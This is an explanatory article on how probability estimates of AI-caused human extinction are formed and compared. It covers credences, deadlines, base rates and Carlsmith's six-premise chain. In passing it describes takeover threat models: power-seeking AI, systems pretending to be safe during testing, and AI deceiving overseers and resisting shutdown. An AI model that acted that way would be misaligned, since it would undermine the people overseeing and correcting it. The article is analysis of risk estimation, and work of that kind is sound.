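# Probability estimates of AI catastrophe within a decade: how they are made and what would justify one

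## What the published figures claim

For several years researchers, company executives and professional forecasters have published estimates of the chance that AI will kill everyone or do comparable harm. Such an estimate is informally called p(doom), short for "probability of doom". The figures run from far below 1% to above 95%. Some are for the death of every human being, others are for a loss of human control over AI, and many have no time limit. An estimate from September 2026 brought the practice to a mass audience.

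On September 8 of that year Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to act as their developers intend), replied that Coxon was right and wrote, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work). Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) printed both posts and a third by their colleague Samuel Marks, who thought extinction or something similarly bad could come "in the next few years". Hubinger rated the risk from existing models as low, as Maxwell (2026) reported in *Anthropic Researcher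 Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, and was worried about systems that improve themselves.

Coxon's post had drawn more than 110 million views when Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* described the reaction. Many people saw Hubinger's reply as a communications blunder, and others saw it as fear marketing by a company weeks away from selling shares to the public. Darren Jones, a former British Treasury minister, called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, called the rhetoric "deranged" and doubted that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, called the number "a hunch with a percent sign". According to Axios, part of the trouble was that a 10% p(doom)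 can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside an AI laboratory, while outsiders heard something like Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe.

Some reports also changed Hubinger's deadline or credited the figure to Coxon. Hubinger wrote "within the next decade" in September 2026, which means by September 2036. Coxon's "by the end of the decade" means by the end of 2029 or 2030, depending on how one counts decades, and Coxon gave no percentage. The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, combines Hubinger's percentage with Coxon's deadline and credits the result to Coxon, although the article itself gives Hubinger's figure correctly. Shendruk quoted Hubinger word for word but a few lines later restated the claim as a greater than 10% chance that AI destroys us "by 2030". *Anthropic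 researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (2026), in The News International, has "within the decade" in its subheading and "within the next decade" in its first paragraph. *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), on the Chinese site 凤凰网, kept the ten years but attributed the figure to Coxon.

Coverage also tends to drop the "above" from "above 10%". That figure is a lower bound, which someone who believes 11% and someone who believes 60% could both assert, but Maxwell's headline gives a flat 10%. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) omits the deadline and gives the chance that AI "could" kill everyone, which is a probability of a possibility. Taken literally, that forecast would come true if an AI had the power to kill everyone but never used it. The natural reading of Hubinger's post is that the figure is the probability that AI will kill everyone.

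### A probability for something that can happen only once

Hubinger's figure is a credence, a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. It can't be a measured frequency, because the next ten years will happen only once. Others who publish such figures describe them in the same way. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, joined the board of its nonprofit in September 2026. His *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (Christiano, 2026) offers his numbers as "a way of stating my subjective beliefs" and disclaims any model that would make them precise or stable. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Nobel Prize in physics in 2024 and is the most widely quoted source of such figures, has called his own "all just gut feelings", according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*.

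In October 2026 Hinton told the Guardian that he was not predicting anything, but wanted to convey that something extremely serious had a real chance of happening. He was responding, according to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), to Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who had objected that Hinton's probability estimate was not based on science or research. If his answer is taken literally, the estimate is a warning expressed as a number, and there is little point in using it in calculations. But a month earlier he had told the BBC that 1% would be a silly answer, which makes sense only if the number reflects how likely he thinks the event is.

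A credence is usually explained in terms of a bet. A person with a credence of 10% in some event should regard ten cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens. For extinction such a ticket is worthless, since nobody would be left to collect, so the money has to change hands first. Suppose a doubter gives a worrier $100 today, and the worrier promises to repay X dollars in ten years if humanity still exists. If the worrier's credence in extinction is p, the expected repayment is (1 − p) × X, and the deal is fair when X = 100 / (1 − p). Ignoring interest, X is about $111 for a credence of 10% and about $101 for a credence of 1%. That $10 difference is small compared with the effect of interest rates, or of a simple preference for having money now, so these bets explain what a credence in extinction is but are a poor way to measure it.

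Credences can also be interpreted through track records. A forecaster is well calibrated if about one in ten of the events to which they give 10% happens, about three in ten of those to which they give 30%, and so on. Calibration is a property of a collection of forecasts, so a single outcome cannot establish it. A world still intact in September 2036 would be compatible with a credence of 1%, 10% or 40%. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies expert prediction, found that many experts are too vague to be held to account. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes his remedy, which was to tie each forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait. Harford points out that waiting is a problem when the forecast is the death of all humans. Any evidence of calibration therefore has to come from the same person's forecasts about other things.

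### The events behind the word "doom"

A credence is a credence in something, and p(doom) leaves the something open. At least four kinds of outcome go under the name.

Extinction is the death of every human being. The main forecasting panels define a global catastrophe as an event that kills over a tenth of humanity within five years, counting only people who were already living when the five years began. At the present world population, that would be more than 800 million deaths. Disempowerment is the permanent loss of human control over the future. It need not involve mass death, since AI systems could govern a world in which most people go on living. Some speakers also refer to "really bad" or "catastrophic" outcomes without defining them.

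Hinton has given similar probabilities for different outcomes and timeframes. In 2023 he gave about 10% for AI having catastrophic consequences for humanity. In 2025, TechSpot reported that he gave 10 to 20% for AI eventually taking control away from humans. In an interview summarised by Digital Watch, he gave 20% for catastrophic harm within twenty years. In September 2026 he told the BBC that 10% for human extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate", as quoted in Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). A month later he gave 10 to 20% for extinction within the coming decades. A reader who sees "Hinton: 10–20%" in a list of p(doom) figures cannot tell which of these statements it refers to. The similar numbers also don't show that his view is stable, because someone who gives the same probability to losing control and to everyone dying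 must think that the first almost always leads to the second, and Hinton has not said so.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave an even vaguer figure. When an interviewer asked him for his p(doom) in September 2025, he said that he hated the term and put a 25% chance on things going "really, really badly" and 75% on their going "really, really well". Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) explained the question as one about AI destroying humanity, but Amodei specified no event or date. Because his two numbers add up to 100%, any middling future must count as one or the other. Shendruk defines p(doom) as the probability of extinction, yet lists Amodei at 10–25% in a table of p(doom) values.

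| Speaker and occasion | Figure | Event | Deadline | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, September 2026 | above 10% | AI kills all humans | ten years | Axios |
| Hinton, 2023 | about 10% | catastrophic consequences for humanity | none | 凤凰网 |
| Hinton, 2025 | 10–20% | AI takes control from humans | "eventually" | TechSpot |
| Hinton, interview with Nicholas Thompson | 20% | catastrophic harm to humanity | twenty years | Digital Watch |
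| Hinton, October 2026 | 10–20% | extinction | coming decades | 凤凰网 |
| Amodei, September 2025 | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none | Axios |
| Christiano, September 2026 | 4% and 15% | irreversible loss of control | one year and three years | Christiano |

Extinction cannot be more probable than a global catastrophe over the same period and from the same causes. Every extinction is also a global catastrophe under the panels' definition, because everyone alive five years before the last death dies within those five years. The two probabilities are related by P(extinction) = P(catastrophe) × P(extinction | catastrophe), where the last term is the probability of extinction if a catastrophe happens and is at most 1. To be consistent, anyone who gives extinction a 10% probability within ten years must give a global catastrophe at least 10%. They should give it much more unless they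 think an AI disaster large enough to kill 800 million people would almost always kill everyone.

Disempowerment fits into the scheme less neatly. Extinction ends human control, so it counts as disempowerment too. But a pandemic engineered by terrorists using AI could kill a billion people and leave the survivors in charge, and an AI takeover could leave everyone alive. Christiano's figures are for "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", and he says only that if superintelligence escapes control, "most people could die". Suppose, for illustration, that a loss of control has a one-in-three chance of killing everyone. His 15% over three years would then imply a 5% chance of extinction by that route. His 15% therefore doesn't show that he is more worried about extinction than Hubinger, whose figure is 10%.

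An estimate also needs to specify which causes count. Axios lists under "doom" people using AI to make biological weapons or cripple infrastructure, autonomous systems deceiving their overseers and resisting shutdown, and AI improving itself in ways nobody can follow. A war between states racing to build AI might or might not count. GDN Online noted that Hubinger did not explain how AI would kill everyone, so it is unclear how much of his figure, if any, covers deliberate misuse.

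### Conditional and unconditional figures

Many claims about AI risk are conditional. Christiano, for example, expects permanent loss of control if developers build superintelligence without more robust alignment. Someone could be nearly certain of this and still think the danger over the next ten years is small, because superintelligence may not arrive or alignment may improve. Christiano's 4% and 15% are "all-things-considered" figures, which also account for the chance that the condition is never met.

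If S stands for the arrival of superintelligence within the period and E for extinction, the two kinds of figure are linked by

P(E) = P(S) × P(E | S) + P(not S) × P(E | not S).

Two people can give the same probability of extinction while disagreeing about both how likely superintelligence is and how dangerous it would be. Suppose one person thinks superintelligence has a 25% chance of arriving within ten years, puts the chance of extinction at 40% if it does, and considers the risk negligible otherwise. Their overall estimate is 10%. Another person thinks superintelligence is 90% likely to arrive but puts the chance of extinction at only 11% if it does, which also gives about 10%. If they learned that superintelligence had arrived, the first person's estimate would rise to 40% and the second's only to 11%.

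People can easily add or drop a condition when they repeat an estimate. Maxwell opens by reporting a 10% chance that AI could kill all humans "without proper safeguards", a condition that does not appear in Hubinger's post. If proper safeguards have an even chance of appearing and would remove the danger, a 10% risk without them is only a 5% risk overall.

### Converting between deadlines

Figures with different deadlines need a common period before anyone can compare them. The simplest conversion assumes a constant hazard rate h, the chance that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − h and the chance of getting through T years is (1 − h)^T, so the chance that the event happens within T years is

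P = 1 − (1 − h)^T, and going the other way, h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T).

A 10% chance in ten years is thus about 1.05% a year, and 5% in ten years is about 0.51% a year. Hinton's 20% within twenty years is about 10.6% per decade. A figure of 25% by 2100, counted from the end of 2026, is roughly 0.39% a year, or 3.8% per decade. Someone who gives 25% by the end of the century may therefore consider catastrophe less likely in the next ten years than someone who gives 5% for that decade.

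By the same formula, misquoting "within the next decade" as "by 2030" roughly doubles the claim. If the hazard is constant, a 10% chance over the ten years from September 2026 implies only about 4.4% by the end of 2030, while a 10% chance by the end of 2030 implies about 22% by September 2036.

The assumption of a constant hazard is hard to defend for AI, though. Very few people who worry about extinction from AI think every year carries the same risk. Hubinger calls the danger from present models low and fears what comes after them. At a constant rate, his 10% per decade would add up to about 54% by 2100, but his post doesn't support that conclusion, since the danger may well peak and then decline.

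Suppose instead that all the risk comes with superintelligence, at or soon after its arrival, and that superintelligence is certain to arrive by 2100. Then 25% by 2100 means a 25% chance that the arrival goes fatally wrong, and the figure for the next ten years is 25% times the chance of arrival in that time. That is 2.5% for someone who thinks arrival within ten years is 10% likely, and 20% for someone who thinks it is 80% likely. The constant-hazard answer of 3.8% is right only for someone who puts the chance at about 15%. An estimate for the century is therefore little guide to the next decade without a view about when superintelligence will arrive.

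According to 凤凰网, Hinton used to expect the dangerous period in 30 to 50 years, later in 10 to 20, and now in perhaps ten or less. If his 10 to 20% estimate is a judgement about how that period will go, it could stay the same while his implied risk for the next ten years rose from almost nothing to nearly the full 10 to 20%.

Christiano's two figures imply that the annual risk rises after the first year. A steady 4% a year would give 11.5% over three years, but he says 15%, so the risk in the second and third years must average about 5.9% a year. The ten-year figure depends on the risk after that. It would be 15% if the risk fell to zero after the third year and about 44% if it stayed at 5.9% a year. He has not said which he expects. His figures establish only that the ten-year probability is at least 15%, because a cumulative probability cannot fall as the period grows.

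Before anyone can assess a published figure, then, its author has to specify:

1. The event, with a rule for what counts as AI having caused it. "All humans die" is clear about the outcome, but leaves open whether a war or a man-made pandemic in which AI played a part would qualify.
2. The deadline, preferably as a date. "This decade" and "the next decade" are too easy to confuse.
3. The conditions. A figure that assumes superintelligence, or the absence of safeguards, needs a second probability for that assumption before it can stand beside an unconditional one.
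4. Whose belief it is. Coxon and Marks were reporting what people who build AI believe. Hubinger wrote "we" for the claim that AI could kill everyone and "I personally" for the number, which makes the 10% his own credence and no estimate of Anthropic's.

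## Figures from past frequencies

An insurer estimates a driver's chance of an accident by counting accidents among similar drivers. Those drivers are the reference class, and the share of them who had an accident is the base rate. Someone estimating the probability of extinction by AI can likewise look for similar past cases and count how many ended in disaster. Freitas-Groff collected dozens of such classes for superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*. The case for this method comes from Tetlock's research on forecasting, which found that the best forecasters usually start from a base rate and then adjust it.

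### One event, many classes

Every case belongs to many classes with different rates, which philosophers call the reference class problem. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) adapts a definition of the problem from *The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007) and illustrates it with a rodeo where 99% of the crowd got in without paying. The share was 10% among the Boy Scouts present and a third among the Canadians. Alfred, who attended, is both a Canadian and a former scout, so the chance that he got in without paying is 99%, 10% or 33%, depending on the class used. The narrowest class is no help because Alfred is its only member.

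Roth and Tolbert show that the problem is less severe for someone who makes thousands of predictions. If two statistical models disagree about many people, the outcomes for those people will show that at least one model is wrong, and its makers can correct it. This correction isn't possible for a single prediction, such as whether AI will cause human extinction.

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, treat the problem of choosing comparable past events as a matter of degree. For car accidents, estimates might differ by 20% depending on the data, which is good enough for an insurer. A Greek exit from the euro, which forecasters had to consider in 2015, could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. They consider the problem much worse for extinction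 by AI, and say that none of the proposed classes of events provides any evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

### Extinct mammals and surviving humans

A typical mammal species lasts about a million years. At a constant hazard rate, its chance of extinction is about 1 in a million per year, or 1 in 100,000 per decade. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) compiles estimates for mammals ranging from 0.023 to 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, which is between about 1 in 4 million and 1 in 56,000 per decade.

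Their own calculation uses only the fact that *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years. At a constant hazard rate, a risk of 1 in 87,000 per year would have given humanity only a 10% chance of surviving this long, so the true risk is probably lower. A risk of 1 in 14,000 per year would have given it about a one in a million chance, which almost rules out that rate. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, lowers the rate that gives a 10% chance of survival to 1 in 870,000 per year.

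The three upper bounds are about 1 in 8,700, 1 in 1,400 and 1 in 87,000 per decade. The actual risk from natural causes could be anywhere below them, and the typical mammal rate is below all three.

### What zero cases can establish

*Red teaming existential risk from AI* repeats the point, made by critics of longtermism, that the base rate for human extinction is zero, but concedes that this is only mild comfort. Zero cases in n trials do not make the probability zero. If the probability per trial is p, the chance of n trials without the event is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n when n is larger than about 30, a result statisticians call the rule of three. Humanity has survived 20,000 decades, so the rule gives an upper bound of 3 in 20,000, or about 1 in 6,700 per decade. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use the same reasoning with 10% instead of 5%.

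Laplace's rule of succession gives an estimate instead of a ceiling. It initially treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After s events in n trials, the probability of an event in the next trial is (s + 1)/(n + 2), which for zero events is 1/(n + 2). For humanity's 20,000 decades, that is about 1 in 20,000.

When the record is short, the estimate depends mostly on the starting assumption. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of at least one event in the next m trials, after n trials without any, is m/(n + m + 1). Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years without causing extinction, so the formula gives 10/92, or 11%, for the next ten years. ChatGPT came out four years ago, so the formula gives 10/15, or 67%, for chatbots. For superintelligence, which has no track record, it gives 10/11, or 91%. These figures are absurdly high because the rule starts by assuming a 50% chance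 of extinction in the first year, and a few uneventful years are too few to correct that assumption. Dividing time into months or decades instead of years would also change the figures.

The same weakness affects the argument that new technologies have often caused alarm and never killed everyone. Freitas-Groff listed past inventions that an observer might reasonably have feared would cause extinction and applied 1/(2n + 2), a variant of Laplace's rule with a different starting assumption. The published results correspond to ten broad categories of invention, which give a 4.5% chance that the next threatening technology causes extinction within ten years, or to about 90 separate inventions, which give about 0.5%. Laplace's rule would give 8.3% and 1.1%.

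So the same history can give figures that differ by more than a factor of ten, depending on how one groups the inventions and which rule one uses. Calculating an upper bound avoids the choice of rule, but at 99% confidence the bound is 37% for the ten categories and 5% for the separate inventions, which is too high to be reassuring. Freitas-Groff also expects the estimates to overstate the risk, because they ignore everything else known about human survival.

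### Hazards missing from the record

Humanity's survival for 200,000 years is evidence only about dangers that existed during that time. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues limit their bound to risks that have stayed constant or declined, and exclude nuclear weapons, climate change caused by humans and AI. To show how far a new hazard can exceed the bound, they cite John F. Kennedy's remark that the odds of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis were between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the risk in 1962 alone would have been more than four times their most cautious ceiling. Kennedy's odds were a guess and the one in a thousand is an assumption, but neither is outlandish. The bound may be too low today even for natural hazards. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, report risk researcher Seth Baum's caution that the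 bound leaves out how old threats interact with the fragility of modern civilisation.

An extinction rate from the past can be far too low once a new cause of extinction appears, as has happened with other animals. *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* uses a background rate of two extinctions per 10,000 species per century, based on the last two million years. At that rate, about nine of the 29,400 vertebrate species in the study would die out between 1900 and 2050, but 543 vertebrate species are already known to have disappeared since 1900. An estimate from the fossil record would have been too low by a factor of about 60, because human activity on its present scale, the main cause of the losses, is almost absent from that record.

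A survival record may also suffer from survivorship bias. People can only study a past that they survived, so past frequencies understate the kinds of catastrophe that leave no observers, as Rowe and Beard (2018) note in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*. The true risk may have been high all along, and humans may have been lucky.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this possibility with models in which a species needs time before it can investigate its own history. If the extinction risk were 1 in 1,000 per year and scientific ability arrived by chance, on average after a million years, nearly all such species would die out before developing science. The few that succeeded would do so unusually early, typically after surviving for about 1,000 years. A 200,000-year record of survival is therefore still evidence against a high risk, and in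 this model the bias raises the ceilings by less than a factor of two.

The bias becomes severe only if science always takes close to 200,000 years to develop. The three authors find that implausible, partly because art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before modern behaviour became widespread in Europe. Their defence works for natural hazards but helps less with technology, because the record of dangerous technology is short and anyone alive to consult it will necessarily find no extinctions. But smaller disasters leave witnesses, and no invention has yet caused one that killed a tenth of humanity.

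### Species that met a more capable one

If the danger from AI is that something more intelligent takes over, the natural precedent is the arrival of humans. According to the figures Freitas-Groff uses, about half of all species of megafauna (the largest land animals) and two-thirds of the genera died out after people reached their part of the world. These rates are far higher than any in the general mammal record.

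These rates are also based on a single newcomer, humans. Gorillas and chimpanzees are clever too, and as far as anyone knows they have not wiped out other species. If the class is the arrival of any of the eight great ape species, the 50% falls to 6.25%, and if it is the arrival of any of the roughly 450 primate species, it falls to 0.11%. Freitas-Groff also includes mammals introduced to islands, where each new predator raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points and new herbivores did not raise it.

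Converting these rates to a ten-year figure requires another assumption, about how fast AI would affect the world, because the megafauna disappeared over tens of thousands of years. If AI acted at the speed of a biological species, it would cause practically no extinctions in ten years. If the pace depends on computation instead, what matters is how soon AI will have done as much computing as all humans had done by the time the megafauna died out. Freitas-Groff used an existing forecast of AI development to put the chance of reaching that amount within ten years at about 25%, and multiplied the megafauna rates by it. The result, at most 16.5%, therefore depends on that forecast as well as on past extinction rates.

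The precedent could overstate or understate the risk from AI. Humans spread disease and hunted for food, which AI would not need to do, and people, unlike the megafauna, can design the potential threat. On the other hand, the gap between superintelligence and people might be wider than the gap between people and mammoths. Freitas-Groff leans slightly towards thinking the rates are too low, but has no strong view.

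### Extrapolating from small disasters to large ones

The frequency of smaller disasters may indicate how often to expect one larger than any yet seen. In many kinds of disaster, deaths roughly follow a power law, meaning that the chance that an event kills at least x people is proportional to x^(−a), for some constant a. This is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, and extending the line to eight billion deaths gives a probability of extinction.

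In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal extrapolated a power law from a dataset of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over fifty years. This gave a probability of 3 in a billion for extinction by terrorism in the next fifty years, which titotal advises against taking seriously. The data cover about three orders of magnitude in the number of deaths, and the extrapolation covers seven more. If the fitted line curved slightly downward, the estimate would be at least a thousand times smaller. The exponent also varied between 1.5 and 3 over the period. Extrapolated over seven orders of magnitude, those two values give probabilities that differ by a factor of 10^10.5, or about 30 billion.

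The choice of reference class matters here too. Freitas-Groff used a power law that Millett and Snyder-Beattie had fitted to biological attacks to calculate a chance of about 1 in 90,000 that a given attack kills everyone. With one attack a year, that is about 1 in 9,000 per decade. Titotal's figure for terrorism of all kinds is 6 in 10 billion per decade, nearly 200,000 times lower, even though that category includes biological terrorism.

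Deaths caused by AI are a still weaker basis for an estimate. Freitas-Groff tried to fit a distribution to a database of AI incidents, but at most a few dozen of them involved a death. The results made AI more likely to kill eight billion people in a single year than all AI companies since 1982 were to do so over their whole existence, which Freitas-Groff called a fluke of the fit. More data would not remove the main objection, which titotal also raises, that a distribution fitted to past incidents describes today's AI systems, while the worry is about later ones.

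Asteroid risk illustrates what sound extrapolation requires. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, astronomers can infer how often large asteroids strike because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can relate an impact's energy to its frequency. Researchers can also use data from nuclear tests and a few physical assumptions to calculate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky with dust and ruin agriculture worldwide.

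Astronomers can then improve on the base rate by tracking individual asteroids. Asteroids at least a kilometre across hit the Earth about once in 500,000 years, or 1 in 5,000 per century. Surveys have now traced the paths of 95% of them. This evidence lowers the estimate for the coming century more than twentyfold, to 1 in 120,000, according to ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins. However, the chance of extinction is less certain than the chance of impact. Scholars disagree about whether some people would survive an asteroid like the one that ended the age of the dinosaurs, and titotal notes that there are no data on how likely humanity is to deflect one.

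There are no small AI takeovers to count, and no physical law relates a system's abilities to the deaths it causes. Present systems differ from a superintelligence in what they can do, so their failures may not be a sound basis for estimating how often a superintelligence would fail.

### Choosing a starting point

Freitas-Groff did not pick one class. The document gives each a weight, with the most for species that met a more capable one and the next most for other suspected causes of human extinction, and then averages them. For extinction caused by AGI by 2070 the results run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with averages between about 0.03% and 4%. The ten-year results, which refer to the first ten years after superhuman AI arrives, are these:

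| Freitas-Groff's class | Lowest | Highest | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other suspected causes of human extinction | 0 | 0.011% | 0.0011% | 0.00007% |
| Species or genera that met a more capable one | 0 | 16.5% | 1.6% | 0.10% |
| AI incidents, extrapolated to 8 billion deaths | 0 | 0.10% | 0.014% | 0.028% |
| Serious defects in consumer products | almost 0 | 58.5% | 2.3% | 0.065% |
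| Threatening inventions | 0.5% | 5.9% | 3.6% | 2.5% |
| All classes, weighted | – | – | 1.0% | 0.007% |

The two averages in the last row differ by a factor of almost 150. The arithmetic mean depends mostly on the highest entries, while very low entries affect the geometric mean much more. For 10% and 0.001%, the arithmetic mean is about 5% and the geometric mean is 0.1%. If the weights express how likely each class is to be the right one, the arithmetic mean is the correct one to use, because the overall chance is the sum of each class's rate times the probability that the class applies.

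One of the lowest published figures is a guess by Vasco Grilo, an independent writer on catastrophic risk, that the chance of human extinction from all causes in the next ten years is about 1 in 10 million. Grilo starts from the mammal extinction rate of 1 in 100,000 and goes lower because mammals usually die out through competition from other species or changes in climate, and humans are more widespread and resilient than most. Grilo would want something like an AI disaster that killed a million people in a year, or a quantitative model with empirical inputs that gave a high risk, before changing the estimate much.

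The demand for evidence is reasonable, and it helps that the starting point comes from real extinctions. But using it assumes that mammals are the right reference class. People who fear superintelligence expect a competitor more capable than humans, and competition is one of the two causes of extinction that Grilo sets aside. Almost none of the mammals in the record faced a competitor so much more capable than themselves, and those that later met humans went extinct much faster than the background rate.

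Grilo's figure of 1 in 10 million also depends heavily on the choice of class. Suppose someone gives only a 1% credence to the class of species that met a more capable one, takes its ten-year mean of 1.6%, and thinks superhuman AI has a 10% chance of arriving soon. Multiplying these gives about 1 in 60,000, more than 150 times Grilo's figure. Keeping to 1 in 10 million requires being almost certain that the precedent is irrelevant or that superhuman AI is not coming soon.

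The same table gives little direct support to a figure above 10%. Only two kinds of entry reach 10%: product recalls, which are very different from extinctions, and the megafauna rates calculated with humans as the only relevant newcomer and time measured in computation. Someone who arrives at 10% has usually added evidence about AI itself, and a later section covers how strong that evidence must be. A base rate can still be a useful check, because forecasters who start from one have to name the class they chose and explain why their figure differs from its rate.

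## Figures from multiplying the steps to catastrophe

Base rates contain no information about AI itself. Forecasters who want to use such information often split the catastrophe into steps that would all have to happen, estimate a probability for each step and multiply. For any four events A, B, C and D,

P(A and B and C and D) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B) × P(D | A, B and C).

Every factor after the first is a probability conditional on all the earlier steps having happened. The formula is always correct, so errors come from the numbers people put into it and from listing steps that a catastrophe doesn't require.

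### Carlsmith's six premises

The most influential estimate of this kind is by Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. Joseph Carlsmith, who then worked at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, considered AI systems that make plans, understand what they could gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as scientific research or military strategy. His argument had six premises, each conditional on the ones before it:

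1. By 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build such systems: 65%.
2. There are strong incentives to build them: 80%.
3. It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to deploy: 40%.
4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause more than a trillion dollars of damage: 65%.
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40%.
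6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that drastically lowers the value of the futures open to humanity: 95%.

The product is 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounded to about 5%. Multiplying only the first four premises gives a 13.5% chance of an AI failure costing more than a trillion dollars. He thought humanity might well recover from such a failure, since a trillion dollars is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. He gave the third premise a probability below 50% because he expected testing to reveal many problems before deployment and was unsure how often a system would successfully pretend to be safe.

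In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to above 10%, but the report still gives the old figures for the premises. Setting the first premise to 100% would have raised the product only to 7.9%, and setting the first two to 100% would have raised it only to 9.9%. Expecting powerful AI sooner therefore cannot fully explain the revision. He must also have become more worried about a later step, or about routes to catastrophe outside the six premises.

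He never claimed much precision. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also noted that he and the people he talked to most about the subject, who were his friends and colleagues, were heavily selected for being worried about it.

Twelve reviewers gave their own probabilities, though some merged or skipped premises. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), arrived at more than 77%, which is over three million times the philosopher David Thorstad's 0.00002%. In 2023 a group of superforecasters, generalists with a measured record of accurate forecasts, assessed the same premises. The table compares their combined answers with those of Carlsmith, Thorstad and four other reviewers: Daniel Kokotajlo, Ben Garfinkel, Wallace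 and one who stayed anonymous.

| | 1. Feasible | 2. Incentives | 3. Hard to align | 4. Major damage | 5. Loss of power | 6. Catastrophe | Overall estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
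| Anonymous reviewer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Superforecasters, 2023 | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |

Wallace and the anonymous reviewer both estimated 2%, but for nearly opposite reasons. Wallace doubted that anyone could build such systems by 2070 but thought they would be very dangerous if built. The anonymous reviewer was almost sure they would be feasible but expected people to prevent major damage. If both learned that the systems were feasible, Wallace's estimate would rise to about 17% and the anonymous reviewer's only to 2.5%.

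Thorstad's total is so low mainly because of two entries, 0.1% for the difficulty of alignment and 0.5% for the loss of power, which together lower the product by a factor of 200,000. Anyone assessing the total should therefore ask what evidence could justify being 99.9% sure that alignment won't be much harder than building something dangerous but attractive.

### A chain for the next ten years

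Carlsmith's argument covered almost fifty years and ended with a loss of power, which people might survive. An estimate like Hubinger's, of more than 10% for AI killing everyone by September 2036, needs different steps. Here are two sets of illustrative values for them:

| Step, given the earlier ones | Higher example | Lower example |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence arrives within the ten years | 0.5 | 0.2 |
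| Its developers lose control of it | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Everyone dies as a result | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| The last death comes before the deadline | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Product | 6.4% | 0.1% |

The two examples differ by at most a factor of four at any one step, but their products differ by a factor of 64. Neither set of values is extreme, and someone could move from one to the other through a few moderate changes of mind.

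Two forecasts from November 2026 suggest different values for the first step. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote that he expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because it has advanced so fast in mathematics. Earlier that year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. If "expects" means a probability above one half, his forecast supports a first factor above 0.5 for 2036, and 0.8 would be a natural reading. Later that month, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. Erdil's figures suggest a first factor between 0.2 and 0.5, or somewhat more if AI surpasses human experts well before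 it can do all physical work.

Raising the first factor from 0.5 to 0.8 brings the higher example to 10.2%, close to Hubinger's figure. In the lower example, raising it to 1, which treats the arrival of superintelligence as certain, gives only 0.5%. Different expectations about the speed of AI progress can therefore account for at most a fivefold difference between these two forecasters, and the rest of their disagreement is about what happens after superintelligence arrives.

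Multiplying the first two factors gives the probability that developers lose control of a superintelligence within the period, which is 20% in the higher example and 2% in the lower. Christiano's estimate of 15% for an irreversible loss of control within three years is much closer to the higher figure.

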